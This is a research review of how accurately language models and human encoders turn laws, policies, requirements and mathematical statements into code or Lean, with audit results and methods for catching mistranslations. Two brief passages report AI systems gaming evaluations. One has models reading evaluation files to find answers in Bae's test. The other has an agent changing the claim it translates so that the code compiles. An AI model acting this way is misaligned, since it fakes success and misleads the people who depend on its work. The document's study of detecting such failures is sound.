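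Revision helps only up to a point. The code that Kim and colleagues generated did not run without it, but when they allowed 14 rounds, scores fell by 12.7 points on the GDPR and 16.3 points on Korea's privacy law. They acknowledge that their revision loop shows only that the code is a well-formed decision procedure, not that it preserves the meaning of the law.

The five studies measured success in different ways, so their results are not comparable:

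| Study | Model that wrote the code | Source text | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and Breaux | GPT-4o | Data-breach laws of US states | 182 paragraphs from a set covering 13 states | Paragraphs that fully match a handmade encoding | 40% in one attempt, 62.1% within three |
| *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* | ChatGPT-5 | GDPR, Article 6 | One article | Expert review | A list of errors, no rate |
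| Graus | GPT-5.1 | Dutch Environment and Planning Act | 58 decision models, 13,080 test cases | Same answer as the government's model | 51–53% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5 | EU AI Act, GDPR, Korean privacy law | Real and invented cases, including 406 Korean decisions | F1 score for finding violated articles | 90.7, 61.2 and 55.3 |
| Bae | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Korean SME rules | 10,901 company-years | Agreement with Bae's own encoding, then with companies' disclosures | 98.9%, then 89.0% |

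### Code that runs and code that matches

Of GPT-4o's translations of the data-breach laws into Python, 99.2 percent ran without error. This is an easy test to pass, because the code mostly stores pieces of the law's text. In Maryland, for example, a company must tell people about a data breach but may delay if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede an investigation. The Python version records this permission, its conditions and a link that marks it as an exception to the duty. Running the code creates these records but doesn't determine whether a particular company may delay.

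Singhal and Breaux then compared the records with ones that Singhal had written by hand. Their main result is that 89.4 percent of these comparisons matched, counting the best of several attempts at each paragraph. Only 40 percent of paragraphs matched completely on a single attempt, because a single mismatch rules out a complete match.

Even the individual comparisons can overstate how well GPT-4o did. It passed the check for exemptions in 85.9 percent of cases, but mostly because the paragraph had no exemption to find. When there was one, GPT-4o reproduced it correctly only 37.5 percent of the time. But the comparison required nearly identical wording, so some mismatches may be harmless. The people who encoded Australia's Copyright Act also wrote rules that differed in form but not necessarily in effect.

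Graus measured the similarity of two decision models by comparing the paths between points in their diagrams, with each point labeled only as an input, a decision or an output. Two models whose diagrams have the same shape therefore get a perfect score, even if one permits everything the other forbids. GPT-5.1's model for wind turbine noise scored 0.85 out of 1 but gave the same answer as the government's model in only 30 percent of the test cases.

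Conversely, a model for alarm systems scored only 0.37 for similarity but gave the right answer every time. It left out steps that pass a value along unchanged, which make up about half of the steps in the government's models.

### Right answers on test cases

The Dutch government uses these decision models on a website where people check whether they need a permit. Graus tested the 58 models with few enough possible inputs to try every combination. GPT-5.1 was given the questions and possible answers from the official model, so starting from the law alone would have been harder. However, Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, and newer language models may well do better.

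In the best of five attempts, 19 of the 58 generated models agreed with the official one in every case. But someone without an official model to compare against would not know which attempt to choose.

Counting every combination equally can also give a useless program a high score. Another of the official models determines whether the builder of a wind turbine has to notify the authorities. It uses the answers to four yes-or-no questions, and the duty applies to only one of the 16 combinations of answers. A program that always answered "no duty" would be right for 94 percent of the combinations but would miss every turbine that the duty covers.

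Kim and colleagues used an F1 score, which avoids this problem because it ignores cases where the program correctly finds no violation. It combines recall, the share of actual violations that the system finds, with precision, the share of its reported violations that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the Korean privacy cases, recall was 80.0 percent and F1 was 55.3 percent, which implies a precision of about 42 percent. More than half of the violations the system reported were therefore false alarms.

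Not all of these were translation errors. GPT-5 wrote the code, but a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, read the facts of each case and answered the questions about them that the code depends on. When Kim and colleagues stopped tailoring the questions to each case, recall on the Korean cases fell by 38 points. This tailoring happens after GPT-5 has encoded the law, so the score depends heavily on how well the system reads facts.

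### An answer key from someone else

The tests of the Dutch and US encodings share a weakness, because the correct answers came from another encoding of the same law. Bae instead used a record written by others, the annual reports in which companies listed on the Korean stock market state whether they are SMEs.

Given the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that agreed with Bae's own encoding 98.9 percent of the time but with the companies only 89.0 percent of the time. Bae's encoding agreed with the companies 89.1 percent of the time, so Gemini had closely reproduced Bae's interpretation, including its mistakes.

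The remaining 11 percent is not simply an error rate either. In a sample of the disagreements, Bae attributed about a third to ownership requirements that the encoding left out and about a quarter to companies that had used up a grace period before the data began. Some companies may also have misjudged their own status.

Most cases were easy. Gemini's rules agreed with the companies 86.6 percent of the time even when it received no legal text. The harder cases more often involved companies that were close to a revenue ceiling or covered by a transitional provision. When Korea introduced new ceilings in 2015, this provision let companies that had been SMEs under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018.

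One of Gemini's programs was written without this transitional provision. It instead gave the companies the ordinary three-year grace period under a different article. This produced the same answers through the 2017 fiscal year, so test cases from those years would not have exposed the mistake. After that, the results can differ, because the transitional provision arguably denies these companies the ordinary grace period.

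Lawyers could reasonably disagree about that last point. The two readings give different answers for 189 company-years. The companies' reports supported Bae's reading in 130 and the alternative in 59. A test that used only Bae's encoding would have marked the alternative wrong, although no court or ministry has settled the question.

Models can also pass a test by finding the answers. Bae discarded a first round after the names of evaluation files turned up in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, every program written without any legal text included the correct revenue ceiling. When Bae repeated the test in isolated folders, only 60 percent of these programs did.

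### Errors that recur

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* gives no error rate, but its legal experts explain what was wrong with ChatGPT-5's rules. Together with the Korean results, their review shows several kinds of mistakes:

- **Dropped exceptions.** If the selected provisions don't include an exception, the model may never apply it. For companies covered by Korea's transitional provision, Claude Opus 5.5's rules for 2015 agreed with the disclosures 93.5 percent of the time when it had the provision and 34.8 percent when it did not.
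- **A factor turned into a rule.** Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, one consideration in judging whether consent is free is whether a company makes a service conditional on consent it does not need. ChatGPT-5 dropped the words "inter alia" (among other things) and wrote that such consent is never free.
- **Missing conditions.** A company may process data before signing a contract if the customer asked it to take steps towards one. A sub-rule on when such processing is unlawful did not mention that the request has to come from the customer.
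- **Narrower scope.** Article 6 allows processing that protects someone's "vital interests". ChatGPT-5 limited these to interests essential for life or physical integrity.
- **Invented content.** One rule referred to an "EU legal mandate", a phrase that does not appear in the relevant provision.
- **Content moved between main rule and sub-rule.** ChatGPT-5 put the requirement that a company can prove consent into the main rule, but put the right to withdraw consent into a sub-rule. It also added the GDPR's general principles to the rule on contracts, although they apply to all processing. Someone who compared the rules could conclude that processing based on consent is exempt from them.

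The experts' objection to the narrower scope is debatable. They argue that private property can be a vital interest, but recital 46 of the GDPR, in its explanatory preamble, describes an interest "essential for the life" of a person. The prompt included an instruction to consult the recitals, so ChatGPT-5 may have been following it. Expert judgement is the only one of these measures that assesses meaning directly, but experts can disagree or be wrong.

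People who judge the translations can also overlook errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a session in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 translated four legal statements. The author, who judged the results alone, did not notice three of the failures until preparing the paper.

### One rule, four yardsticks

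ChatGPT-5's rule about consent shows how the same output can pass some tests and fail others. In Python, it might look like this:

```
if service_requires_unneeded_consent:
    freely_given = False
```

This code runs without error. It also matches a reference encoding if the person who wrote the reference simplified Article 7(4) in the same way.

Test cases may not reveal the problem either. Suppose a flashlight app does not work unless users share their contacts. The program classifies their consent as not free, which is very probably right. To expose the error, a tester would need a case in which consent is free even though the service depends on it, perhaps because users can easily get the same service elsewhere. A tester who has also overlooked "inter alia" has no reason to write such a case.

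A lawyer who compares the code with Article 7(4) can see the problem without a test case, because the article lists the factor only as a consideration, while the code treats it as decisive. Correcting the code is harder. The program could prompt a person to weigh the circumstances, as the encoding of the British Nationality Act did for vague terms, but it would then no longer decide the question automatically.

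### Applying a rule and writing it as code

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on applying a law to one person at a time and compared them with an engine that runs rules somebody has already encoded. Writing the law as code is a broader task, because the code has to cover everyone.

One of their tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's license (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C), and anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt (D). An applicant therefore meets this requirement if

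A or (B and not C) or D

Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no license in all three attempts, although this person qualifies under D. In March 2026, the model got seven of the 68 spacecraft scenarios wrong, and when Simpson and colleagues repeated each of the seven ten times, it never gave the right answer. A month later, most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed.

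The engine was right in all 225 scenarios across four areas of law and insurance. It ran reference rules that were already correct, so its perfect score measures how accurately it executes rules, not how accurately a model translates legal text into them. A fair test of translation would have run whatever rules a model drafted from the legal text.

Simpson and colleagues guarantee that the engine applies its rules correctly, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of writing faithful rules. In their process, a model drafts and revises rules, which must then pass test cases from subject-matter experts. They withhold the quality thresholds, the number of revisions and the criteria for scoring drafts, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the process. Simpson and both co-authors work for Aethis, the company that develops the engine.

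The engine also outscored three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. This is better evidence for the approach as a whole, since the engine needed rules for each task. But Simpson prepared those rules, so the result does not show how often a model writes faithful rules without help.

A model can be good at solving cases directly or at translating rules into code without being good at both. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), smaller reasoning models did fairly well when they solved tax cases directly, but solved only a handful when they had to translate the rules and facts into a logic program without worked examples. Translation without worked examples was the most successful method for OpenAI's o3, a larger model.

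A strong model can also write code for a weak one to apply. Qwen2.5-7B answered 44.6 percent of questions about US telemarketing rules correctly on its own and 92.0 percent with the code and checklists from Kim and colleagues' system. GPT-5, which wrote the code, scored 90.7 percent when it answered directly. The code therefore made little difference to the strong model's accuracy, but it let a much cheaper model answer about as accurately.

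### Company policies and software requirements

Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the product as turning a policy into formal rules paired with plain-language versions. Byron Cook, who works on automated reasoning at Amazon, said that the product "can verify accuracy by up to 99%" in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026).

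*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports a soundness of over 99 percent, which means that its system very rarely confirms an answer as valid when it is not. This is not the share of policy rules that the system translates correctly. Soundness also does not count the valid answers that the system fails to confirm, so a cautious system could score well while confirming very little.

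AWS's *Prove it part 2* says that a proof backs each of the product's verdicts. The proof shows only that the verdict follows from the formal rules. If a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the formal rule counts from purchase, the product could prove that a customer is too late when they still have time.

Developers also use formal policies to restrict what AI agents may do. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) presents a system that translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. Automatic checks reject policies with invalid syntax, contradictions or rules that have no effect, and a language model judges whether the policies match the instructions. The automatic checks would not detect a refund limit of 500 dollars if the instructions set it at 50, so the language model has to catch that error.

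There is some reason to doubt that language models can reliably turn laws and policies into code. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found that models explain access policies fluently but cannot reason precisely enough about what the policies permit, even when they work from their own explanations.

Software requirements raise the same problem. Engineers often state them in linear temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time. "Whenever the pressure is too high, the alarm must sound" might become

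G(high_pressure → F alarm)

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A system that sounds the alarm an hour late satisfies this formula, although the engineer surely wanted it to sound at once.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) translates requirements in two stages. A trained model first puts the English into an intermediate form, and fixed rules then convert that form into temporal logic while preserving its structure. Quansah and Bonnah attribute the reliability of such tools to logical guarantees rather than statistical confidence, but the guarantee for the conversion does not cover the model's first step. If a requirement says that an alarm must sound immediately and the model leaves out "immediately", the fixed rules will preserve the mistake.

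## Expert audits of formalized mathematical statements

Mathematical statements leave less room for doubt than engineering requirements, where only the engineer can say whether an alarm that sounds an hour late is acceptable. A competition problem normally has one intended meaning, and experts can usually agree on whether a formal version matches it. Thousands of these translations are also public, often alongside the original wording, so auditors can check a whole collection instead of waiting for errors to surface. If skilled people often mistranslate even these statements, vague wording cannot be the only cause of bad translations.

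### Competition problems and textbook exercises

miniF2F is a set of 488 mathematics problems, many of them from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem comes in English and in Lean, and researchers use the set to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. A system that receives only the Lean version gets full credit for proving it, even if it asks for less than the English does.

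Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, imagined an AI system that enters an olympiad made up of these problems. The system would have to translate each problem itself and would earn credit only for proving what the problem asks. They checked all the pairs by hand and went back to the original competition wording where the English was faulty. About 40 percent of the formal statements contained an error. Their results cover three groups:

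- 16 statements that nobody could prove, for instance because of missing brackets or the wrong library function.
- 88 "simplified" statements, which might leave out part of the question, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers.
- 81 "excessively simplified" statements, whose goal differs substantially from the original.

If no statement belongs to two groups, these make up 38 percent of the set.

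One of the unprovable statements formalizes the problem of proving that if a real number r satisfies ∛r + 1/∛r = 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The encoder wrote the cube root as r^(1/3). For negative numbers, Mathlib's power function uses a more advanced definition, which an encoder who knows only school mathematics has no reason to suspect. Under this definition, (−8)^(1/3) is 1 rather than −2. Some negative values of r therefore satisfy the first equation but not the second, which makes the formal statement false.

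Another problem asks for the largest value of AMC + AM + MC + AC when A, M and C are non-negative integers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, which A = M = C = 4 achieves. The formal statement claims only this:

A·M·C + A·M + M·C + A·C ≤ 112

This is true but too weak, because it does not require any choice of numbers to reach 112. It would still be true with 1,000 in place of 112.

Such weaknesses make AI systems look better than they are. An older system, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, proved 47 of the 81 oversimplified statements but only 17 of the corrected versions. A stronger one, Goedel-V2, proved 73 of the oversimplified statements and 55 of the corrected versions.

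However, some of the corrections are debatable. One problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original formal version named the points' four coordinates and stated the equations they satisfy, which many mathematicians would accept as a fair translation. Ospanov and colleagues called it excessively simplified because the solver no longer has to set up the geometry. In another problem, they removed the assumption that three denominators are nonzero because it was not stated in the contest paper. But the assumption was implicit, since a fraction with a zero denominator is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so a solver of the corrected version has to rule out three cases that no contestant would consider.

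The 40 percent therefore includes every formal statement that differs from the task contestants faced, and the share that changes the problem's meaning is probably lower.

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six senior PhD candidates who do research with Lean check whether formal statements matched the meaning of the original problems. Two annotators compared each pair independently, and a third, more senior annotator reviewed their comments and made the final decision. They found errors of meaning in 16.4 percent of the statements in miniF2F and 38.5 percent of those in ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks. They judged 859 statements, the size of the two sets combined, so the percentages correspond to about 80 and 143 statements.

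One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that a root of the polynomial x⁵ + √2x³ + √5x² + √7x + √11 is algebraic of degree at most 80. The formal version replaces √11 with 11 and requires a degree below 80. The second error is a missing equals sign, as in the household benefit and at Compound.

Chen and colleagues also counted it as an error when a formal statement included a number that the original problem asked for but did not give. Despite this strict rule, their error rate for miniF2F is less than half the rate Ospanov and colleagues found. The two teams probably disagreed less about the mathematics than about what counts as an error.

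Two audits of ProofNet produced closer results. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 statements, or 32 percent. The audit combined three rounds of reading with software that looked for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and suspiciously easy proofs. ProofNet's error rate may be higher because an encoder has to know how Lean defines the concepts of university algebra and topology.

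People wrote all of these statements, but Chen and colleagues' own small model did about as well. The same annotators judged 13.9 percent of its miniF2F translations and 30.6 percent of its ProofNet translations to be wrong. The comparison is approximate because the model translated only part of each set.

### Code released with new research

Errors in benchmark code distort scores, but in the code that accompanies a research paper they could mislead people about whether anyone has proved a theorem. OpenAI's October release included 290 papers with Lean code, and the code for about 38 of them (13 percent) does not state the main theorem, according to an estimate in Buzzard's Xena post.

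Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete, but he calls the corollary in the code for Lech's conjecture an impressive achievement.

A formal proof can also settle a major question and still prove less than the accompanying papers claim. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample to a famous conjecture, while the papers claim infinitely many.

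OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so the 13 percent is not a rate of mistranslation. It also doesn't show that the code for the other 252 or so papers matches them, because in many cases nobody has systematically checked. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect failures there. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the release's pairs of written and formal mathematics "diverge in subtle or significant ways", though they don't give a count.

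Meta made a stronger claim in the spring of 2026, when it announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote several responses from Lean experts. One examined a book in which, according to Meta, the system had formalized 56 percent of the target statements. The expert could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that the statements the system had proved in an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments cover individual books, so they do not give an error rate for all 26. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

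### Definitions behind the statement

A short formal statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The statement relies on an AI-generated library, in which Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions. These include definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

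Buzzard considers a proof to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list. The theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and no proof of it would compile.

The argument does not work for every form of theorem. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with Lean code, warns that its main theorems would be vacuous if no object satisfied the code's definitions. Definitions with this flaw would make the theorems easier to prove, so a compiling proof is no evidence that the definitions are right.

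### The theorem and the written proof

If the Lean statement of a paper's theorem is faithful, a Lean proof of it shows that the theorem is true, but not necessarily that the paper's written proof is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a polynomial, p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, and the claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the Lean proof compiled even though the written proof was wrong.

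In a second test, the written proof correctly showed that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least 0. It did this by changing to a basis in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped this step and wrote the sum directly as a sum of squares, which is also valid, so Lean did not check the written argument.

They then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code and described two discrepancies in detail:

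- **Lemma 8.6.** This lemma concerns the solution of an auxiliary equation, and limits the size of the solution's first m derivatives in terms of a given function F. The written version uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the code uses m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative. The difference arises because the two proofs add up the frequencies of F in different ways.
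- **A bound on the effect of pressure.** This step helps to show that two solutions must be the same. In the written proof, the bound depends on a measure of how much the two velocities differ locally. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, and its proof uses different inequalities. It holds at every moment in the time interval, whereas the written version holds only at "almost every" moment.

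Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the main theorem. F has derivatives of every order, so the code can safely use an extra one. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

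Whether these are mistranslations depends on what the code was supposed to translate. OpenAI describes the code as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. If "results" means only the main theorems, the code can prove them in any valid way. If it includes every lemma, at least these two are missing in their published form. A mathematician who borrowed Lemma 8.6 for another problem might wrongly believe that Lean had checked the published bound.

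Two examples cannot show how common such differences are, but Bastounis and colleagues expect more of them because a system that only needs its proof to compile may replace a faulty written argument with a different one.

### A disputed counterexample

In August 2026 a mathematician questioned whether one of OpenAI's Lean proofs was about the right objects. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had announced a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, with Lean code. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* explains that the conjecture concerns groups with two properties. The first, called ICC, means that the group is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), restricts how the group can act on infinite-dimensional spaces. Connes conjectured that such a group is determined by its von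 Neumann algebra, a structure built from the group. A counterexample needs two different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

The day after the announcement, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas published a paper that called the disproof invalid. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports Nielsen's conclusion that one of OpenAI's groups had neither property. The article gives three possible explanations for how Lean could have accepted the proof anyway:

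- The code's definition of property (T) did not match Kazhdan's.
- The proof covered only part of the group.
- The group in the code was not the one in OpenAI's written description.

Nielsen also had Lean-accepted proofs of both objections, according to the paper's abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes in a post on the social network Mathstodon. Unless Lean has a bug, it cannot accept proofs that the same group both has and lacks a property, so the two sides must have formalized different groups or different definitions.

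OpenAI's counterexample has held up. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), also from August, concludes that OpenAI's construction produces infinitely many different groups that have both properties and share the same algebra. MathWorld now lists the conjecture as disproved. The mismatch was therefore probably in Nielsen's account of the construction. A claim of mistranslation can itself contain a translation error, even when the objection has been proved in Lean.

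### Why the rates differ

The audits counted different things in different kinds of collections:

| Collection | Audit | Statements or papers | Share | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | 488 | About 40% | Errors and simplifications |
| miniF2F | Chen and colleagues | 488 | 16.4% | Changes of meaning |
| ProofNet | Chen and colleagues | 371 | 38.5% | Changes of meaning |
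| ProofNet | *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* | 371 | 32% | Mistakes found by reading and with software |
| OpenAI's papers with Lean code | Buzzard, Xena | 290 | About 13% | Code that does not state the main theorem |

Benchmark statements have high error rates partly because nobody uses them in further proofs. A system completes its task once it proves that an expression is at most 112, although this does not show that 112 is the maximum. A mathematician who needed the maximum for another proof would soon notice the omission.

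Mathlib's definitions and theorems are constantly used this way, and experts review them before they enter the library. Buzzard considers Mathlib trustworthy for this reason, but he gives no error rate. The rate is probably much lower than in the benchmarks, but the audits here did not measure it. An error in Mathlib could also do more damage. Proofs that depend on a wrong definition would remain valid, but the theorems would not mean what their names suggest.

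Some benchmark makers now use a similar review. For *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), five Mathlib contributors formalized 200 algebra problems. Two reviewers then each spent more than 20 hours checking and correcting the formalizations, with help from outside experts. Of the 100 hardest problems, 38 required definitions that Mathlib did not have, so the reviewers had to check those definitions as well.

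### What the rates imply for laws and policies

The benchmark rates are the best guide to what happens when capable people translate short, precise statements and nobody reviews or uses the results. A benefit rule is usually longer and less precise. If a rule has ten provisions, each with the 16.4 percent chance of an error that Chen and colleagues found for miniF2F, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.836¹⁰, or about 83 percent. The teams in the bankruptcy experiment had a similar failure rate, with faults in 13 of 15 tools.

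Law could be easier to formalize than mathematics in some respects. A benefits agency can run its program on real cases, and claimants may complain about the results. Some of the mathematical errors also come from peculiarities of Lean, such as its treatment of cube roots, but many do not. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a benchmark of program specifications in Lean, which are closer to executable rules than theorems are, and found faults in 80 of the reference specifications. In one, an "or" in place of an "and" cancelled a requirement. In another, missing brackets meant that a sum had to be both odd and even. Someone encoding a tax rule could make either mistake.

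OpenAI's release suggests a different risk for governments that publish rules as code. People may assume the code covers the whole law when it covers only some provisions, much as readers may assume a paper's Lean code proves its main theorem. Agencies could prevent this by listing the provisions the code leaves out.

Legal encoders could copy Mathlib's approach by sharing reviewed definitions of terms such as "household" or "income" across many programs. More people could then notice mistakes, as the French researchers did when they read OpenFisca's code. But using a definition is less likely to expose its errors in law than in mathematics. A wrong definition in Lean often prevents someone from proving a theorem they know is true, while a program with a wrong definition of income runs normally and pays the wrong amount.

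## Automated and test-based ways to find a wrong translation

A faulty benefits program may give no warning, so someone has to look for the error. Most methods compare the formal specification with something else, such as a list of correct answers, another program or the source text. Each finds only the errors that affect its comparison.

### Compilation

Compilation is the easiest check to run because it needs only the code. It catches misspelled names, missing brackets and attempts to add a date to a sum of money. It can't catch a wrong threshold, because "below 1,000" and "at most 1,000" are both grammatical.

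*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this check misses. (This is not the Zhang team that collected smart contract flaws.) AI systems translated 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. The研究 team's own system was a GPT-5.2 agent that could search Mathlib, request drafts from a specialized model and read the compiler's error messages. Its code compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two language models accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful. In an earlier study by the same group, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), the corresponding rates were 89.5 and 60.5 percent for 400 theorems. That study used the same four textbooks and a similar agent, so it isn't independent confirmation.

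Access to the compiler's messages increased both the number of translations the judges accepted and the number that compiled but were not accepted. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. When it could read the messages and revise its code, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were not accepted therefore rose from 9 to 76. An agent can remove compiler errors by changing the claim it is translating. In runs with these messages, the judges accepted 82.9 percent of translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5 percent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps anyway, but a high number of steps is still a good reason to read the translation carefully.

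Running more proof checkers does not help either. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately mistranslated a version of the Goldbach conjecture, which claims that every even number n from 6 upward is the sum of two odd primes p and q. Instead of p + q = n, the Lean statement in effect requires

(p + q) − n = 0

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and using 3 for both primes satisfies the condition for every n. Six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof because the formal statement is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

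A proof that compiles protects against errors in reasoning. According to Xena, three of OpenAI's October papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

### Test cases with known answers

A test case consists of some facts and the correct answer under the rule. The tester gets a list of the cases where the program's answer is different, and can use the list without understanding the code. Tests find any divergence between the rule and the program that affects one of the chosen cases, and miss all the others.

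Choosing the right cases matters more than having many of them. In the 1,000-euro example, the program errs at one income out of 2,000. If a tester draws 500 incomes at random, allowing repeats, the chance of missing the error is

(1999/2000)^500 ≈ 0.78

or about 78 percent. Reducing this to 5 percent would take about 6,000 draws, three times the number of possible incomes. A single test at exactly 1,000 finds the error.

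Random cases work much better if the tester draws them from real claimants and many of those are at the threshold. If one household in twenty lives on a pension of exactly 1,000 euros, the chance that 60 randomly chosen households include none of these, and so fail to reveal the error, is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent.

Missing exceptions are harder to find because a test case must meet several conditions at once to reveal one. The exception that OpenFisca left out applied to families with one child, an overseas address and a high income. If such families made up 0.2 percent of all cases, a test of 500 random cases would miss the omission about 37 percent of the time. A tester who writes one case for each exception in the statute can find the omission with a single case, but has to notice the exception that the encoder overlooked.

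The Goldbach example needs a different kind of test. Checking whether the statement holds for n = 20 doesn't expose the error, because the real conjecture also holds there (7 + 13 = 20). The tester has to check whether the statement rejects 3 and 3 as a solution for 20, as it should. Karazoupis tested this pair against 999,998 even numbers, and the statement wrongly accepted it for all of them except 6, where 3 + 3 is correct.

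### Comparison with an existing system

If another program already applies the same law, a tester can run both on the same facts and list the cases where they disagree. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers in advance, and so can try millions of cases and find rare disagreements. Somebody then has to decide which program is wrong in each case. When French researchers compared their encoding of family benefits with OpenFisca, an older program, they found that the error was in OpenFisca.

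The comparison misses any error that both programs contain. It can also introduce errors if the team assumes the old system is correct. In 2010, for example, a correct replacement for Washington's prison software would have failed this test for many prisoners with sentence enhancements, and a programmer might have put the old error back in to make it pass.

### Independent double encoding

When no other program exists, a second encoder can translate the source text without seeing the first translation. Comparing the two translations then shows which clauses they differ on. It is better to compare the translations' answers than their wording, because encoders can write the same rule in different ways, as the participants in the Copyright Act experiment did.

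Suppose each encoder misreads 20 percent of the clauses, and each clause has only one plausible wrong reading. If their errors are independent, both misread 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the clauses, and the comparison can't reveal these errors. If the second encoder instead repeats 60 percent of the first's misreadings, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent:

| | Independent errors | Second encoder repeats 60% |
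|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only one wrong (visible) | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong (unseen) | 4% | 12% |

The second pair has three times as many undetected errors as the first, but it looks better to a project manager because its two encodings agree on 84 percent of the clauses instead of 68 percent.

In Lean, a computer can sometimes show that two statements agree in every case by proving that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that a human expert had confirmed and compared them with accepted translations of the same statements by other versions of their agent. The computer proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent, including 67 whose wording differed. The expert's confirmation therefore also applies to the second translation in each of these 113 pairs. The other 70 pairs remain undecided, because failing to find a proof does not mean that the statements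 differ.

### Proving consequences that ought to hold or fail

Instead of writing a second encoding, a tester can write down consequences that the specification ought to have and let a computer try to prove them. Unlike a test case, one proof can cover infinitely many cases. The difficulty is choosing consequences that a wrong translation would violate. For example, the faulty version of the benefit rule still satisfies the plausible check that a household with a higher income never receives more.

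Testing consequences that should fail can be just as useful. Zhang and colleagues used a textbook statement that any nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix should not be a counterexample, because the zero matrix has no inverse. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so in the agent's translation this set meets every condition yet lacks the identity matrix, which makes the formal statement false.

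*IronSpec* (2024), by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, turns this approach into a routine for software written in Dafny. For example, a specification of sorting might require only that the output be in ascending order. It should reject [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500], because a number is missing. The tester asks the verifier to prove that it does. A failed proof may only mean that the verifier needs more help, so the tester then tries to prove that the specification *accepts* the wrong answer. If that proof succeeds, the specification is faulty. The researchers wrote 70 such proofs for five small specifications in which they had planted errors, and found every error. Only 21 of the proofs needed extra work.

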